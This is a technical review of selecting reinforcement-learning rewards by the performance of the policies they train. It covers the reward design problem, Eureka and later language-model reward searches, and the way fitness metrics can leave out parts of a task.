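# Selecting reward functions by the performance of policies trained on them

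## What it means to choose a reward by the policy it trains

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal. The program is called the agent, and it acts on an environment, such as a simulated robot, a board game or a maze. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A reward function, or reward for short, is a formula, often a few lines of code, that assigns a number to each step. The return is the sum of these numbers over an episode or a lifetime, usually discounted so that later steps count for less.

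A training run starts with an untrained policy, lets the agent act for many steps, and adjusts the policy to increase its return. The resulting policy depends on both the reward and the learning setup, which consists of the learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings the designer fixes beforehand, such as the learning rate), and the training budget. It also depends on the seed, the number that determines the random draws made during training, so the same reward can produce a good policy with one seed and a poor one with another.

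*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were suboptimal. Some of these rewards lead to reward hacking, where a policy scores highly on a reward or metric but fails the designer's intent, meaning what the designer wants from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) recounts a case from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent rode in circles when they gave it a small reward for travelling in the right direction but did not penalise it for travelling in the wrong one.

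Through this trial and error, designers already choose rewards by their results, though informally. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch the policy and revise the reward. A reward search makes this procedure explicit. A proposer, which may be a person, a random sampler, an evolutionary algorithm or a language model, supplies many candidate rewards. The search trains an agent on each candidate, scores each trained policy with a separate fitness metric F, and keeps the reward whose policy scores best. If F counts arrivals at the goal, the circling bicycle scores zero and the search discards its reward, even if nobody spots the error in the formula.

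### The reward design problem

The formal version comes from asking why animals learn from hunger, pain and pleasure when evolution selects for reproductive success. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treated an animal's built-in rewards as the result of a search over the rewards a given learner could have, in which evolution favours those that lead to high fitness in the environments the learner is likely to meet. The same formulation applies when an engineer chooses the reward.

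The problem has four ingredients. There is a world M, consisting of the possible states, the possible actions and the rules by which actions change states. There is a space of rewards, meaning every reward function that the search may consider. There is a learning procedure A, which takes a reward R and returns a policy A(R) trained on it in M. And there is the fitness metric F, which takes a policy and returns a single number. The task is then to

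maximise F(A(R)) over all R in the space of rewards.

The expression, read from the inside out, describes picking a reward R, training on it to get the policy A(R), and scoring that policy with F. F never takes R as input, so whether a reward resembles the metric or makes sense to a reader doesn't directly affect the score. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the designer can access F only through queries that take a policy and return its score. Testing a new reward therefore requires a training run, which places the agent's search for a good policy inside the designer's search for a good reward. A is also part of the problem statement, since a different algorithm or a longer training budget may change which reward scores highest.

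Papers differ in what they use F to score. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) apply it to the agent's whole history in an environment, including early mistakes, and average over a distribution of environments. Under their definition, a reward gets credit for making the agent learn faster, even if every reward leads to the same policy in the end. Ma and colleagues apply F to the policies that training produces.

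If the space of rewards includes the metric itself, turned into a reward, then by definition the best reward in the space scores at least as well on F as the metric does. A search that tries a finite sample of rewards and scores them on noisy runs can miss the best one, so this guarantee doesn't extend to the reward it returns.

The expression does not test whether F matches what the designer wants. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer rewards reaching the destination and penalizes crashing. The agent drives on the shoulder because no term in its reward penalizes doing so. Suppose that F also counts only arrivals and crashes. A policy that drives on the shoulder then scores as well as one that keeps to its lane, so the search has no basis for rejecting the reward that produced it. Sorg sets this difficulty aside by assuming that designers understand their own preferences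 and can state them. The formal theory therefore addresses the gap between R and F, but not the gap between F and the designer's intent.

### Hungry and thirsty

Singh and colleagues illustrated the definition with a small simulated world, since known as Hungry-Thirsty. It is a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with gaps connecting them. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations change between agents' lifetimes but not during them. The agent can move in four directions, eat and drink. Eating ends its hunger for one time step, but fails if the agent is thirsty. Drinking ends its thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on each later step.

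Fitness increases by one for every time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but an agent that stays beside the food soon becomes thirsty and can no longer eat, so high fitness requires walking back and forth between the two corners.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table estimating the future return of each action in each state. The candidate rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each case. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of these numbers over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best combination compares with fitness as follows.

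| State of the agent | Fitness for the step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Because a meal lasts one step, the agent is hungry almost all the time, so the first two rows apply at almost every step. Their reward is 0.04 higher when the agent is not thirsty, a difference that is absent from the fitness measure. The last two rows give a higher reward when the agent is thirsty, which would be hard to justify just from reading the reward function. Singh and colleagues left the not-hungry states out of their analysis of thirst because those states occur so rarely.

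They compared this reward with two ways of training on fitness alone. The simpler one gives a positive reward when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, and it did very poorly. The more flexible one allows any two values, one for hungry steps and one for the rest. It did better, but many of the 3,240 rewards still beat it throughout the agent's lifetime (p < 0.00001 in paired tests).

Singh and colleagues presume that the gap between the two fitness-based versions comes from the agent's initial estimates, which are near zero. If every hungry step gives a small negative reward, the estimate for any action the agent has tried falls below zero, so untried actions look better and the agent keeps exploring. A reward made only of zeros and positive numbers cannot produce this effect. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step doesn't change the best possible behaviour in this world,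 but it does change how the agent behaves while learning.

The thirst term helps for a different reason. Under fitness alone, a drink brings no reward until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten, and the learner has to trace the benefit back over all those steps. With the extra 0.04, a drink improves the reward immediately. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow band around that value gave any advantage. Measuring fitness also exposed a small-scale case of reward hacking. Some other rewards favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agent stayed free of thirst for much more of its life but seldom went to eat, so it achieved little fitness.

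### How another reward can beat the metric

Training on something other than fitness can yield more fitness, but not if the learner is perfect. Suppose A always finds the policy with the highest possible return for whatever reward it receives. Trained on F, it returns a policy that no other policy beats on F, so the policy it learns from any other reward can at best tie. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjectured this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and Sorg's thesis a year later treats it as a consequence of the definitions. The argument requires the agent to add up reward in the same way as the metric, but Sorg points out that designers often train with discounting and then score without it.

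Real learners fall short of this because they have limited foresight, memory, and training time. A policy trained on F may therefore be far from the best one for F, and a reward that compensates for the learner's particular limitation can produce a policy that does better on F.

Sorg and colleagues showed this by varying how many steps ahead the agent plans and holding everything else fixed. Their world has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The designer's own reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else. From the worst position, the agent needs to look 8 steps ahead to find the worm. If it plans less far ahead, it often finds no reward in any direction and picks at random. The alternative rewards added a bonus for actions that the agent had not recently taken from its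 current square, which makes it explore the corridors systematically.

At a planning depth of 0, the agent acts randomly whatever its reward. At a depth of 8 or more, the designer's own reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the reward found by search helped greatly, and in some cases an agent with the bonus matched or beat one that planned two steps further ahead without it. A different reward therefore helps most when the learner's ability is moderate.

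In a harder version of the same world, the agent can see the worm only when they are on the same square. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, counted the worms eaten over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 sampled environments. Agents that moved at random ate 60.51 worms, agents trained on fitness ate 1.086, and agents trained on the best reward found ate 408.70. That reward weighted the bonus for untried actions at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Training on fitness, the metric itself, did worse than moving at random because the agent's model of the world could not represent a moving worm. The model predicted food where the agent had found it before, so the agent got stuck there.

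In a longer run of this world, Sorg and colleagues added an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked. It ate 0.1153 worms per step, compared with 0.0745 for the agent with the best reward but no such memory. The best reward made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

Lack of time is also a limit, and it can make the best reward rank outcomes in the opposite order to the designer. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world has an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another, and the designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1.0. To eat worms, the agent only has to find their corner and stay there. To eat a fish, it has to pick up a worm, carry it across the grid without eating it and use it at the fish's corner, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent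 can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit from it, and the best reward was strongly positive for worms and strongly negative for fish. From 26,000 steps on, it was positive for fish and negative for worms. Agents trained on the designer's own values, with the most helpful constant added, switched to fish only at 40,000 steps.

A reward that punishes fish is a bad reward for any agent with a long life ahead of it. It won because it suited one learner with one budget, and the score F(A(R)) cannot separate what a reward owes to the task from what it owes to the learner. (Later experiments returned to Hungry-Thirsty and changed the learning algorithm.)

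In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, an additional reward that speeds up learning and provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The reward design problem drops that restriction. Singh, Lewis and their co-authors argue that the guarantee is of little use to an agent that never reaches the optimal policy. In their Boxes world, food appears inside boxes only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards made opening a box attractive from the start, so the agent already knew its way to the boxes when the food arrived. A shaping reward would probably have come too early, because its effect wears off with learning and might have gone before the food appeared. With an unrestricted reward, however, the designer has no proof that the optimal policy is unchanged, and only the score on F shows that the agent is still doing the designer's task.

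### Train on the metric first

The first practical step is therefore to train on the metric, F, before searching for a reward. If the learner is strong enough for the task, F is already an optimal reward and a search can at best equal it. Checking this takes one training run, or a handful to account for variation between seeds, whereas a search needs at least one run per candidate. Training on F also avoids adding a second formula that might have its own errors.

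In *Strong Mitigation* (2012), Bratman, Singh and colleagues asked when searching for a better reward is worth the computing time. Earlier experiments had shown that better rewards exist but hadn't counted the time needed to find them. Bratman and colleagues gave each agent a fixed amount of computing time per decision, which it could use either to plan with the designer's own reward or to plan less deeply and search for a better reward. In a small foraging world, searching for a better reward worked better when agents had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning with the designer's reward worked better, and at a depth of 11 steps it was optimal.

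The crossover did not appear in every experiment. In larger foraging worlds where the agent also had to learn how its environment worked, the search performed better at every budget tested. It also performed better on the board game Othello at equal computing time, although at one setting the searching agent took nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary agent that planned to the same depth. These agents adjusted their reward while they acted. Training a fresh agent for every candidate reward takes much more computation, so that kind of search is presumably worthwhile only if the learner is weaker or the designer will use the reward many times.

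Some metrics make poor rewards. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the metric F is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that never succeeds by accident gets 0 at every step and has nothing to learn from. The experiments include training on F itself as a baseline, called "Sparse".

A policy trained on F that scores no better than random moves is a clear sign of failure, and it can score even worse, as did the forager that ate one worm in 10,000 steps. Slow progress is harder to judge because whether it counts as failure depends on the training budget. In both cases it makes sense to find out what is limiting the agent before searching for another reward, since a longer run, some memory or a small penalty on every step may fix the problem with much less effort than a search. In a search, the baseline is the score from training on F, which should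 be tuned as carefully as the other rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, Singh and colleagues tested every reward, including the fitness-based ones, at a range of learning and exploration rates and used its best result.

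## How a reward search runs from start to finish

If training on the metric fails, and a longer run or a better learner doesn't fix it, the designer can search for a reward. Many current systems are modified versions of Eureka, a procedure Ma and colleagues published in 2023. In Eureka, a language model proposes candidate rewards, writing each one as a short Python program. Evolutionary algorithms had searched for rewards before, but according to Ma and colleagues, they adjusted only the parameters of a template that someone had supplied.

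### One round of Eureka

The user supplies a short description of the task, the source code of the simulated environment, and F. For one task, in which a simulated five-fingered robot hand called the Shadow Hand spins an object to a target orientation, the description is a single line. A script trims the code to the part that computes the agent's observations, which shows the variables a reward can use, such as positions, velocities and orientations, but not how the simulator works.

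The description and the trimmed code go into a prompt whose other instructions are the same for every task. Under these instructions, the function must return the total reward and, separately, the value of each component, and it can't use variables that the environment doesn't contain. The prompt also includes a suggestion to pass components through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range, with a named constant (a "temperature") that sets how sharply each one changes.

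The language model writes 16 reward programs from this prompt, each independently of the others. Some of them crash, but the chance that all of them do falls exponentially as the batch grows. If half of all programs crashed, a batch of 16 would fail completely about once in 65,000 rounds. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first batch contained at least one program that ran.

Each working candidate gets one training run with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the policy, which keeps learning stable. Ma and colleagues ran PPO in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of an environment at once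 on a graphics processor and makes learning up to a thousand times faster.

During training, Eureka measures F at regular checkpoints. In the examples that Ma and colleagues print, a candidate's score is the highest value F reached. The highest-scoring candidate goes into the next prompt, and the language model writes 16 new rewards intended to improve on it.

That prompt also contains a text summary of how training went, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. It lists the value of every reward component and of F at ten checkpoints, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The component values are needed because F alone can show that a policy failed, but not which part of the reward was responsible. Under the prompt's rules for reading these numbers, the language model should rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any component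 that hardly changes during training, and bring any component that is much larger than the others back into range.

For example, the second-round reward for Humanoid, a two-legged running robot, added the exponential of the robot's forward speed to the exponential of its torso height. According to the reflection, the speed term climbed from about 1 to 204 during training while the height term stayed near 3.3. In the next reward, the language model divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and subtracted a term that grows with the size of the robot's actions. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

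A search repeats this for five rounds. The prompt keeps only the latest reward and its reflection to save space. Each new round builds on the best reward from the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Eureka stores the best reward so far separately and returns it at the end. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each task and kept the best result, because a search that starts badly may never recover.

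One search therefore needs up to 16 × 5 = 80 training runs, and a task needs up to 400. The 29 tasks in the experiments need up to 11,600 runs in total. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

### An edit to a reward

Ma and colleagues use a reward for the Shadow Hand to illustrate the kinds of change the language model makes. In the table below, *e* is the rotation error, *d* is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and *w* is the object's rotation speed.

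| Part of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20e) | exp(−30e) |
| Distance | d | exp(−10d), limited to the range 0 to 1 |
| Rotation speed | none | exp(−5(w − 0.5)) if w is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × rotation speed |

The first row changes a constant, the second changes the form of a component and the third adds a component. The second change also corrects a mistake in the old total, which added the raw distance and so gave a higher reward when the fingers were farther from the object. The new version gives a higher reward when a fingertip is close.

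The third change introduces a mistake. The new component is labeled a penalty on angular velocity in the code, but it shrinks as the object spins faster. It is near 1 just above the threshold of 0.5 and below 0.01 at a speed of 1.5, so fast spinning is barely penalized. Another Shadow Hand reward in the paper's appendix has a term of the same shape, which the language model described as a penalty for large angular velocities. That reward scored 10.43, compared with 9.29 for the version without the term.

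Each of those scores comes from one training run, so the term may not have caused the improvement. Because F scores only the policy, the search can also keep a component that does the opposite of what its name suggests. Someone who read only the variable names and the language model's explanation would then misunderstand the selected reward.

### Results in 2023

Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) on 29 tasks from two benchmarks. Nine come from Isaac Gym and range from balancing a pole on a cart to turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 come from Bi-DexHands and involve two Shadow Hands, which might pour from a kettle or throw an object from one hand to the other. Both benchmarks include rewards written by the researchers who designed the tasks, which served as the human baseline.

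After each search, Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on the reward it returned. They took the highest value of F among 10 checkpoints in each run and averaged these values over the five runs. They did the same for the human rewards and for training on F itself. Using the highest checkpoint instead of the final policy raises the scores of all the methods. The PPO hyperparameters came with the benchmarks, whose developers had tuned them to make the human rewards work well.

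To compare tasks with different units, they calculated a human-normalised score:

(score of the method − score of training on F) / |score of the human reward − score of training on F|.

A reward scores 0 if it does no better than training on F and 1 if it matches the human reward.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Their more detailed count shows that it matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the first figure presumably counts ties as outperforming. Before averaging, they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 because a few scores were very large, such as 11.98 for one Eureka reward for opening a cabinet drawer.

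Although the learning setup favoured the human rewards, the selection favoured Eureka, which chose the best of up to 400 candidates by their score on F, the same measure used in the comparison. The benchmark designers may have had other aims for their rewards, and nobody recorded how many versions they tried. A higher F also doesn't mean that people will prefer the behaviour. Most of the 20 students who watched two humanoids run preferred the slower one, trained with written human feedback, to the one trained with Eureka's best reward.

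Some of the gain came from letting the language model write arbitrary code. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with Language to Rewards, a method from the same year in which a language model fills in a template and sets the parameters of ready-made reward terms. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints. It still did worse when Ma and colleagues compared its 16 samples with Eureka's first 16, even though they had built many of its reward terms from the human rewards.

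Ma and colleagues tested the rest of the loop in two further experiments. In the first, they removed the reward components from the prompt and left only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, with a larger loss on tasks with many joints. For this test they averaged over the five searches instead of taking the best one, which is a fairer way to measure what the feedback contributes. In the second, they compared a single round of 32 samples with two ordinary rounds of 16, and the single round did worse on both benchmarks. They conclude that the repeated improvement is indispensable, though the second experiment covers only the first 32 of the 80 candidates in a search.

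With the weaker GPT-3.5 as proposer, scores fell but still matched or exceeded those of the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. On several two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues replaced the first round's output with the human reward, and the result beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka every time. On the kettle task, the success rate rose from 0.11 with the human reward to 0.91 after one round of changes. They suggest that human designers usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward.

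Eureka also trained a policy to spin a pen in the Shadow Hand, a task with no earlier solution. A reward search alone was not enough, so training had two stages. The policy first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, using a reward that Eureka had found. It was then trained further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first stage alone nor training on the spinning task from scratch produced a policy that completed a single cycle.

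### How the rewards differ from human ones

To check whether Eureka was just rewriting well-known rewards, Ma and colleagues calculated both the Eureka reward and the human reward for every step of a training run on the Eureka reward, then measured the correlation between them. On the Isaac tasks, most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, including −0.26 for a Shadow Hand reward with a normalised score of 1.45 and −0.30 for the drawer reward that scored 11.98.

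They interpret the negative cases as design principles that go against human intuition. The drawer reward suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. It has a term for the distance between the gripper and the handle, a term for the distance of the fingers, and a term equal to exp(20 × drawer opening). The first two never exceed 1, while the third is about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, which counts as success. Once the drawer moves, the reward depends almost entirely on how far it has opened. This correlation measures how close two rewards are to a linear relationship, so such a steep term can lower it even where both rewards rank the same states in the same order.

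The low correlations show that Eureka wasn't copying the human rewards with small changes. They are weaker evidence about whether the rewards lead to different behaviour, because they compare the two rewards' values along a single training run, not the policies trained on them.

### Separating the formula from its constants

Since 2023, several groups have tested changes to the loop on the same benchmarks. One target is the step that carries forward the best reward of the last round, which may be worse than a reward from an earlier round. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Eureka with the language model DeepSeek-v3, and its performance fell between rounds on 23% of the Isaac tasks. In three quarters of these cases, the language model had changed the reward's constants but not its components. In one Shadow Hand search, the normalised scores from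 the second round to the fifth were 1.045, 0.898, 1.019 and 0.955. Differences of this size could partly be chance, but four rounds of adjusting constants had brought no progress.

Yang and colleagues concluded that language models are better at inventing reward components than at tuning numbers, so their system, URDP, gives the two jobs to different methods. The language model writes 16 rewards, as in Eureka. Before any training, URDP counts how many of these rewards contain each component, treating two components as the same if the similarity of their text or meaning is above 0.95. A component's uncertainty, U, is the share of rewards that lack it. If several whole rewards are near-duplicates, URDP trains a policy on only one of them.

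It then tunes the constants of each remaining reward with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of a function that is expensive to evaluate. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores measured so far and uses it to predict how much each untried setting would improve on the best one. The next training run uses the setting with the highest expected improvement. URDP multiplies this expected improvement by

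exp(−Σ Uⱼ(θⱼ − θⱼ*)²),

where θⱼ is the constant of component j and θⱼ* is its value in the best setting so far. The factor discourages large changes to the constants of unusual components and allows more freedom for components that the language model proposes repeatedly. Yang and colleagues also say that URDP spends more tuning runs on rewards with high uncertainty. Their pseudocode, however, divides the number of runs by the uncertainty, which would have the opposite effect.

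All methods in Yang and colleagues' experiments used DeepSeek-v3 and, for the main comparison, the same number of training runs. URDP averaged a normalised score of 3.42 on the nine Isaac tasks, compared with 1.61 for Eureka and 1.55 for Text2Reward, another language-model method. Yang and colleagues describe the gain over Eureka as 132%, but the scores they list give 113%. On the 20 two-handed tasks, the average success rate was 0.675 for URDP, 0.466 for Eureka and 0.459 for the human rewards.

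URDP also needed fewer training runs to reach its best reward, averaging 39.5 on the Isaac tasks and 57.8 on the two-handed tasks, compared with 68.7 and 80.1 for Eureka. When Yang and colleagues kept the two stages separate but let the language model tune the constants, scores fell on the tasks they tested from all three benchmarks. This supports their view that the numerical method matters as well as the separation. They report that URDP's performance dropped between rounds on only 1% of the Isaac tasks. There are only nine Isaac tasks, so the figure presumably counts repeated searches or rounds.

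### Remembering more than the last round

Other systems change which earlier rewards the language model sees. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes such methods as two fixed rules, one that selects past candidates for the next prompt and one that turns them into new candidates. Eureka selects the best of the last batch and always uses the same improvement prompt. REvolve, from 2025, keeps a population of rewards, selects parents by their fitness and combines or mutates them. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges the rewards in a tree and chooses a branch by weighing its scores against how rarely the search has tried it. R*, also from 2025, sometimes combines two earlier rewards and, like URDP, adjusts the constants in a separate stage. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) summarises an extension of Eureka that produces a quarter of each batch by inserting a component of one stored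 reward into another, without calling the language model.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison on the Isaac and two-handed tasks. Its system, R²E, stores the five best rewards from all rounds. After an ordinary first round, it divides each batch of 16 samples among three prompts. In the Explorer prompt, the language model is given two stored rewards and told to write a structurally different one. In the Guardian prompt, it is given the best reward and told to make the constants more stable without changing the logic. In the Evolver prompt, it is told to combine two stored rewards. The second round uses 12 Explorer samples, two Guardian samples and two Evolver samples. By the fifth round, the batch is split evenly between Guardian and Evolver, with no Explorer samples.

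On AllegroHand, where a four-fingered hand turns an object, Explorer samples scored 4.9 on average, compared with 18.8 for Guardian and 17.7 for Evolver. Most Explorer samples are therefore poor rewards, and their usefulness depends on the occasional one that leads the search in a better direction.

Chang and colleagues ran every method with Qwen3-Max as its language model and 80 candidates per task, then trained five policies on each final reward. The first results column below shows each method's average normalised score on six Isaac tasks. The second shows the average without FrankaCabinet, the drawer task, calculated from their per-task scores.

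| Method | All six tasks | Without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The order stays the same, but R²E's lead over Eureka shrinks from 1.03 to 0.23. On FrankaCabinet the human reward scored only 0.123 on F, so R²E's perfect score of 1 becomes a normalised score of 8.1. With the limit of 3 that Ma and colleagues applied, R²E would average 1.64 over all six tasks and Eureka 1.44. (The individual scores for REvolve average 1.97, not the 1.85 that Chang and colleagues report.) One very high score may also inflate URDP's average of 3.42, since a single score of 12 would contribute 1.3 to an average over nine tasks.

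R²E also had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks in the study. This is better evidence of an improvement than the Isaac average, because success rates lie between 0 and 1, so no single task can dominate in the same way.

The improvement depends on R²E's settings. With eight stored rewards instead of five, R²E scored 0.74 on FrankaCabinet, below RF-Agent's 0.82. With a fixed division of the batch among the three prompts, it scored 6.58 on Ant, a four-legged forward-running task, compared with Eureka's 6.59. Chang and colleagues tested these settings on some of the tasks they used to compare the methods, so part of R²E's lead may come from choosing settings that suit those tasks.

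Their experiments on search size add to Ma and colleagues' findings with 32 samples. Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, despite using 40 training runs instead of 48. On the two-handed task of removing a pen cap, for example, the success rate was 0.75 with five rounds and 0.65 with three. Results also kept improving beyond the usual 80 candidates, with the success rate on the pen task rising from 0.90 to 0.95 at 120 candidates.

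### The language model and the training budget

Scores from these studies are hard to compare because the studies use different language models and budgets. *MLREF* (2026), which uses a tree search on 17 tasks from the same benchmarks, is another example.

| Study | Language model | Candidates per task for each method |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4 | up to 400 for Eureka, in five searches |
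| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-v3 | equal for all methods; Eureka reached its best after about 69 on Isaac and 80 on two-handed tasks |
| *RF-Agent* | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | 80 on Isaac tasks, up to 512 on two-handed tasks |
| *MLREF* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 for each MLREF search, with the best of three searches kept |
| *Beyond Scripted Search* | MiniMax-M2.7 | 72 on locomotion tasks, 128 on others |
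| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 80 |

Several later studies treat 80 candidates as Eureka's budget, but that is the size of one search, and Ma and colleagues ran five and kept the best. This difference may help explain why Eureka performed at or above human level on every Isaac task in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but scored 4.93 on the Shadow Hand task in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the human reward scored 6.94. The later comparisons are fair between methods at 80 candidates, but they do not test Eureka with the five searches Ma and colleagues used.

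Changing the language model can matter as much as changing the search. Chang and colleagues ran Eureka and R²E on the Shadow Hand task with three language models. Eureka scored 0.16 and R²E 0.56 with the small Qwen3-Coder-Flash, 4.93 and 8.96 with Qwen3-Max, and 7.90 and 9.63 with GPT-5.4. Eureka with GPT-5.4 therefore came close to R²E with Qwen3-Max. R²E's lead on this task was smaller with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3-Max, although Chang and colleagues say that R²E gains more than Eureka from a stronger language model. On Ant, moving from Qwen3-Max to GPT-5.4 made little difference to either method.

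R²E's scores rose a little further with newer language models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the best results of the three newest models tested, with a score of 7.99 on Ant and a success rate of 0.977 on the pen task. Switching between the three from round to round did no better than using GPT-5.6 Sol throughout.

Newer models also make the comparison with human rewards less informative. Both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so Ma and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-4 had learned much about them. Models from 2025 and 2026 may have seen the benchmarks, the human rewards and the rewards that Eureka produced. If every method uses the same model, any such exposure affects them all, but it could still raise their scores relative to the human baseline.

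Language-model fees make up very little of the cost of a reward search. Chang and colleagues paid less than 1 yuan (about $0.14) for each R²E search. Training the 80 candidates on four RTX 4090 graphics cards took between 46 minutes for a hovering quadcopter and 12 hours for the kettle task.

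## Writing the fitness metric

A reward search spares the designer from writing a reward, but somebody still has to write the fitness metric F. If F leaves out something that matters, a search that works well will find a reward that serves the wrong goal. A sceptic can therefore argue that the method only moves the risk of misspecification from the reward to the metric.

Part of this objection follows from the definition. A candidate reward R affects selection only through F(A(R)), the score of the policy trained on R. Suppose F measures distance, and two rewards each produce a policy that runs 10 metres, but one policy wears out the robot's knees. The rewards tie, and the search may keep either. If the damaging policy runs 10.1 metres, the search keeps the reward that produced it.

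Let H(π) measure how much the designer dislikes everything about a policy π that F leaves out, in the same units as F. The designer wants to maximize F(π) − H(π), but the search selects π₁ over π₂ whenever F(π₁) > F(π₂). The designer would prefer π₂ if H(π₁) − H(π₂) > F(π₁) − F(π₂). Because the selection rule does not include H, the search selects π₁ even when its lead on F is slight and its H is far larger.

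H can still influence which rewards the search tries. A language model that reads "make the humanoid run" may add a penalty for wasted energy without anyone asking for it. But the search keeps or drops that reward based on F. If the penalty slows the robot down, rewards without it will tend to score higher. If the penalty happens to speed up learning, the search will keep it for that reason, not because it saves energy.

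Automation can also remove a safeguard. A designer who revises a reward by hand watches the policy and may notice a fault they hadn't thought to specify. When F replaces the designer's judgment, only the faults that F measures affect which reward is selected.

### The metrics in Eureka's experiments

Ma and colleagues list the metric for each of their 29 tasks beside the task description given to the language model. The benchmarks' developers wrote the metrics, most of which are a single short expression. Several check much less than the description specifies. The last column of the table below gives an invented policy that could pass each check. Distances are presumably in metres, and where the code has only "distance", the objects are inferred from the task.

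| Task | What the description asks for | What F checks | What could also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour water from one into the other | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding the kettle upright beside the bucket |
| Bottle cap | Hold the bottle in one hand and open it with the other, without letting the cap fall | Cap more than 0.03 from the bottle | Knocking the cap onto the floor |
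| Lifting a pot | Grasp the pot's handles with both hands and lift it to a set position | Pot within 0.05 of the position | Lifting it with one hand |
| Grasp and place | Pick up an object and put it into a bucket | Object within 0.2 of the bucket | Leaving the object next to the bucket |
| Push block | Push two blocks to separate goals | 1 if both are within 0.1, 0.5 if only the left one is | Half credit for ignoring the right block |

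The other two-handed tasks are scored as success or failure, but the last row gives partial credit. A policy that places only the left block gets 0.5, while one that places only the right block gets 0, even though both do equally well according to the description.

The success rate of 0.91 that Eureka reached on the kettle task by starting from the human reward is, according to the listed metric, the rate at which the spout came close to the bucket. Nobody measured how much water arrived. The revised kettle reward that Ma and colleagues print has terms for the distance from the fingers to the handles and from the spout to the bucket's handle, but it has no term for tilting the kettle and doesn't take the kettle's orientation as an input. A policy trained on it therefore has no incentive to pour, and failing to pour would not lower its F score.

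None of this shows that the trained policies behaved like those in the last column. Bringing a kettle to a bucket with two simulated hands is difficult, and most policies that manage it probably have to grasp both objects first. A metric that omits part of the task can still work well if policies that do the measured part nearly always do the omitted part too. The metric's designer has to judge whether they will, and a benchmark score doesn't help with that judgment.

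The same list contains four door tasks whose names, descriptions and thresholds contradict each other. One task with "open" in its name is described as closing the door. These may be errors in the printed list, so they aren't evidence about the metrics used in the experiments. But they illustrate a separate risk. The proposer works from the description, selection uses F, and no step in the procedure checks that the two agree.

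### The humanoid that people preferred

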